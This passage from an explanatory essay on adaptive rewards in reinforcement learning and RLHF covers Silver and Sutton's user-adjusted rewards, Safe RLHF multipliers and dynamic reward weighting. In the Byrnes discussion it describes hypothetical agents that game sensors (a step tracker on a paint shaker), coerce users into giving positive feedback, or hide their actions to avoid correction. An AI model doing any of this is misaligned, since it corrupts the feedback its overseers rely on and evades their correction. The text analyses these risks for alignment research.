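These rewards stayed fixed throughout each lifetime, but a convex MDP separates the objective from the reward in the same way, with $f$ in place of fitness.

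### Rewards that users adjust

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose a changing reward for much more ambitious agents. They object to training on human "prejudgement", where a rater scores an answer before anyone has seen its consequences, because the agent then can't discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate. They prefer *grounded* rewards, which come from the environment. A language tutor's reward could be the student's exam results. A person's report can also be grounded if it concerns a consequence, such as whether a cake tasted good.

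A neural network would turn these signals into a single number. If the user asked to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's feedback would adjust the network while the agent learned. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the grounded signals as the lower-level goal.

Silver and Sutton repeat the argument of *Reward is Enough* (2021) that maximising even one reward signal may produce broadly capable intelligence. But they add that pursuing one signal "does not on the surface appear to meet the requirements" of an AI that users can steer towards whatever they want. Their proposal extends the 2021 hypothesis, which is about how intelligence emerges, to the question of how to specify goals. *Reward is Enough* already gave user feedback as an example of a reward, so the main addition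 is a reward function that feedback keeps revising.

They also keep a scalar objective. In a footnote, they suggest that one could treat the user's feedback as a single reward that forms the agent's overall objective, and the adjusted reward as a tool for maximising it. This is close to the distinction between fitness and reward. Unlike in a convex MDP, nobody has written down an $f$. Users reveal the goal one reaction at a time, so a cost player has no known function whose gradient it could compute, and the convergence theorem gives no guarantee.

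Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the plan would fail with powerful agents. If "steps taken" means steps that a tracker records, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent could force the user to give positive feedback. As for the two levels, Byrnes imagines a network that sets the weights on 100 signals. He argues that if every possible weighting leads to dangerous behaviour, a clever way to choose among them doesn't help.

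That last argument depends heavily on its "if" clause, which Byrnes supports with examples rather than a proof. Byrnes also acknowledges that the proposal is so vague that this reading of it could be wrong. Silver and Sutton expect people to correct bad rewards by trial and error, though they accept that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

Byrnes agrees that trial and error works for now, but expects it to fail once an agent can plan well enough to avoid being corrected, perhaps by hiding what it is doing. This argument is more persuasive because it doesn't require every reward to be bad. The far-sighted agent that settled at 0.65 instead of 0.8 had a similar incentive to keep its later rewards favourable.

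### One update of a multiplier

Developers of language models already adjust rewards during training, in a simpler way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model is the policy, a prompt is the state and a response is the action. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which response people will prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly, and is penalized for changing too much from how it was before this training.

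Researchers added constraints to RLHF in 2023, in methods called constrained RLHF and Safe RLHF. According to Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Safe RLHF trains a second model to predict how harmful a response is and treats that prediction as a cost $c$. It then trains the language model on $r-\lambda c$, where $r$ is the helpfulness score, and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ during training.

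*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the order of operations for one such update:

1. Sample a batch of prompts and have the language model respond to them.
2. Score every response for helpfulness and cost, and compare the average cost with the threshold.
3. Raise the multiplier if the average is above the threshold, and lower it if the average is below.
4. Score the same responses again with the new multiplier, and use these scores for one training step.

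For example, suppose the threshold is 0, the multiplier is 1 and the batch has two responses to the same prompt. Their average cost is 0.5, so with a step size of 0.5 the multiplier rises to 1.25.

| Response | Helpfulness | Cost | Reward at multiplier 1 | Reward at multiplier 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed but risky | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Cautious | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

The risky response had the higher reward before the update and has the lower one after it, even though nobody changed their mind about either response. The next batch comes from a slightly different language model, and the process repeats.

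The experiment in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* uses Pythia-70m, a very small language model. The model that scores its helpfulness is about a hundred times larger, so most of the information about what counts as a good response is outside the learner.

The people who compared responses determined the scores used in the reward, the developer chose the threshold, and the algorithm set the multiplier. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines fixed preference weights with multipliers that change with the constraint violation. The result looks like one weighted sum, but only the fixed weights represent how much anyone values an objective.

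The developer also made the less visible choice to limit only the average cost of responses. It would be more natural to require every response to have a cost of at most 0, but Du and colleagues explain that this is hard to enforce with neural networks, so they and many others use the average. A response with a cost of 3 is then acceptable if three others have a cost of −1. The developer has replaced the per-run criterion from the previous section with an expected-return one, and adjusting the multiplier can't undo that.

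Some methods leave out parts of this setup. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. Du and colleagues keep the multiplier but train two models instead of three. They first train a language model on comparisons of helpfulness, then use it to help train another on comparisons of harmfulness. The combined reward is only implicit in the probabilities that the final language model gives to its responses, because neither model is a separate reward model.

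### Weights that follow the learner's progress

Other methods change the weights without any threshold. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. In the first of their two methods, a person sets the weights on these three objectives and the algorithm multiplies the weighted sum by

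$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ measures how far the latest version of the model extends the set of best trade-offs found so far. The factor is 0.5 if the latest version adds nothing, and it approaches 2 for a large improvement.

They compared this with fixed weights, using three learning algorithms and three weightings. In four of the nine comparisons, the adaptive version did better on all three objectives on average. For example, with the algorithm REINFORCE and extra weight on accuracy, accuracy rose from 0.789 to 0.805, average length fell from 837 to 827 tokens, and clarity rose from 0.977 to 0.988. Accuracy was higher in seven of the nine comparisons, but in some of those the answers were also much longer. The results are encouraging but mixed, and the experiment didn't test whether a changing reward can express a new goal. Multiplying every reward by the same positive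 number never changes which answer scores highest, so the person's weights still define the trade-off.

The second method is for cases where nobody has stated a preference. The algorithm calculates how training on each objective affects the others and shifts weight towards the objectives that help overall. The training process therefore partly determines the trade-off in the finished model. *SAW* (2026) also takes its weights from training data, using how much each reward varies within a batch relative to its average. This relative variation may well indicate where the model can still learn, but it has no obvious connection to what users value.

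A rule of this kind can contain a goal that nobody meant to choose. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), the training algorithm keeps a running average score $\mu_k$ for each subtask $k$ and calls $1-\mu_k$ its headroom. The weights are

$$w_k = \frac{e^{(1-\mu_k)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(1-\mu_j)/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ controls how strongly they favour weak subtasks. With averages of 0.9 and 0.4 and a temperature of 0.5, the weights are about 0.27 and 0.73. The algorithm then applies a minimum weight so that it never neglects a subtask entirely.

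The paper presents this as a kind of curriculum. But without the minimum, the weights are exactly the gradient of the concave utility

$$U(\mu) = -T\log\sum_k e^{(1-\mu_k)/T}.$$

Maximising $U$ amounts to maximising the worst subtask's score when the temperature $T$ is low, which was the delivery robot's goal, and to maximising the average score when $T$ is high. A developer who adjusts $T$ to make training run smoothly therefore also decides how much a weak subtask matters compared with a strong one.

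All these methods assume that putting more weight on an objective leads to more of it. When the agent's response to the weights is exactly optimal, raising an objective's weight provably never lowers its return, but real training can behave differently. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a case for language models that write formal descriptions of workflows. Tripling the weight on one part of the reward failed to improve that part in a Llama model, which went from mostly following the rules to mostly breaking them. A Qwen model responded partly as intended, with side effects. Those weights were fixed, but an adaptive multiplier that rises whenever the agent falls short could keep rising while the extra weight makes things worse.

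A designer can also state such a goal in advance. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single reward with a probability distribution over reward functions. The agent draws several actions independently, and its score is the highest reward among them under a randomly chosen reward function. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for A only, the other gives 1 for B only, and both are equally likely. If the agent draws two actions and $x$ is its probability of choosing A, its expected score is

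$$\tfrac12\big(1-(1-x)^2\big)+\tfrac12\big(1-x^2\big) = 1-\tfrac12\big(x^2+(1-x)^2\big).$$

Maximising this is the same as minimising $f$ in the two-action problem, so the even mixture is the only optimum. The reward for one draw depends on the other draw but not on past behaviour, and no multiplier has to change. Doina Precup co-wrote both this paper and *Reward is Enough*. The designer has to supply more than one scalar reward, but anyone can read the goal from the distribution and the scoring rule before training starts.

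### Which mistakes persist

Updates to an adaptive reward can correct a poorly set weight, such as a multiplier that starts too low, but not a mistake in the goal or the measurements, because the algorithm uses the goal and measurements to compute every later reward.

The difference is easy to calculate in the two-action problem. In each row below, the designer wants A to have a share of one half. The cost player uses follow the leader in every row except the third, where it adjusts a multiplier.

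| Mistake | Long-run share of A |
|---|---|
| The costs of A and B are swapped in a single round | 0.5 |
| The target in $f$ is 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The goal is to use A as little as possible but at least half the time, and the threshold is set at 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The cost player records one in five uses of B as A | 0.375 |

The swapped costs affect one round, so their effect on the average fades, but the effects of the other mistakes persist. In the last row, the cost player evens out the recorded shares. They are even when the true share of A is 0.375, so more training brings the agent closer to that wrong share.

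A flawed cost model can cause problems in two ways. In the earlier example with two responses, suppose it gives the risky response a cost of 1 instead of 2. The average cost is then 0, so the multiplier stays at 1. The risky response's reward rises from 2 to 3, so training favours it more strongly. If the model instead scores every response 0.5 too low, the multiplier can settle with the measured average at the threshold while the true average is 0.5 above it.

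The headroom rule has a similar weakness. Suppose an automatic checker wrongly rejects half of all correct answers on one subtask, so the score on that subtask can never exceed 0.5. The rule counts the missing half as room for improvement. If the other subtask's score is 0.9 and the temperature is 0.5, the misgraded subtask gets at least 69 per cent of the weight, however well the model does on it.

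To fix such mistakes, someone has to revise the goal or the way the system measures it. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) do this in *LEMUR* for simulated control tasks such as closing a drawer. Several teachers compare pieces of behaviour, and a separate reward model for each teacher learns from the comparisons while the agent trains. After every revision, the algorithm relabels all the stored experience with the new reward models. Replacing the old rewards makes sense when a reward model improves, because they were worse estimates of what the teacher wanted. This differs from a cost player raising a multiplier, where the old reward was still the right one for its round.

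Adikari and colleagues' algorithm trains a set of policies with different weights on the teachers, and each person involved picks one at the end. So people, not the feedback, determine how much each teacher counts, and they choose when they can see what each trade-off leads to.

These mistakes are hard to notice from the reward alone. With the squared-difference goal, costs of $(-0.3, 0.3)$ could mean that the agent is at 0.65 with a target of 0.8, or at 0.35 with a target of 0.5. When training succeeds, both costs go to zero whether the target was right or wrong. Similarly, a multiplier of 1.25 could come from a strict threshold that the model nearly meets or from a lax one that it took a long time to meet.

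An auditor would therefore need $f$ or the threshold, the update rule, and the models or records that measure behaviour. The critics' point about inspecting separate objectives also applies to the part of the system that sets the reward. For Silver and Sutton's scheme, the auditor would also need the history of user feedback, and would have to infer from it what the users wanted.
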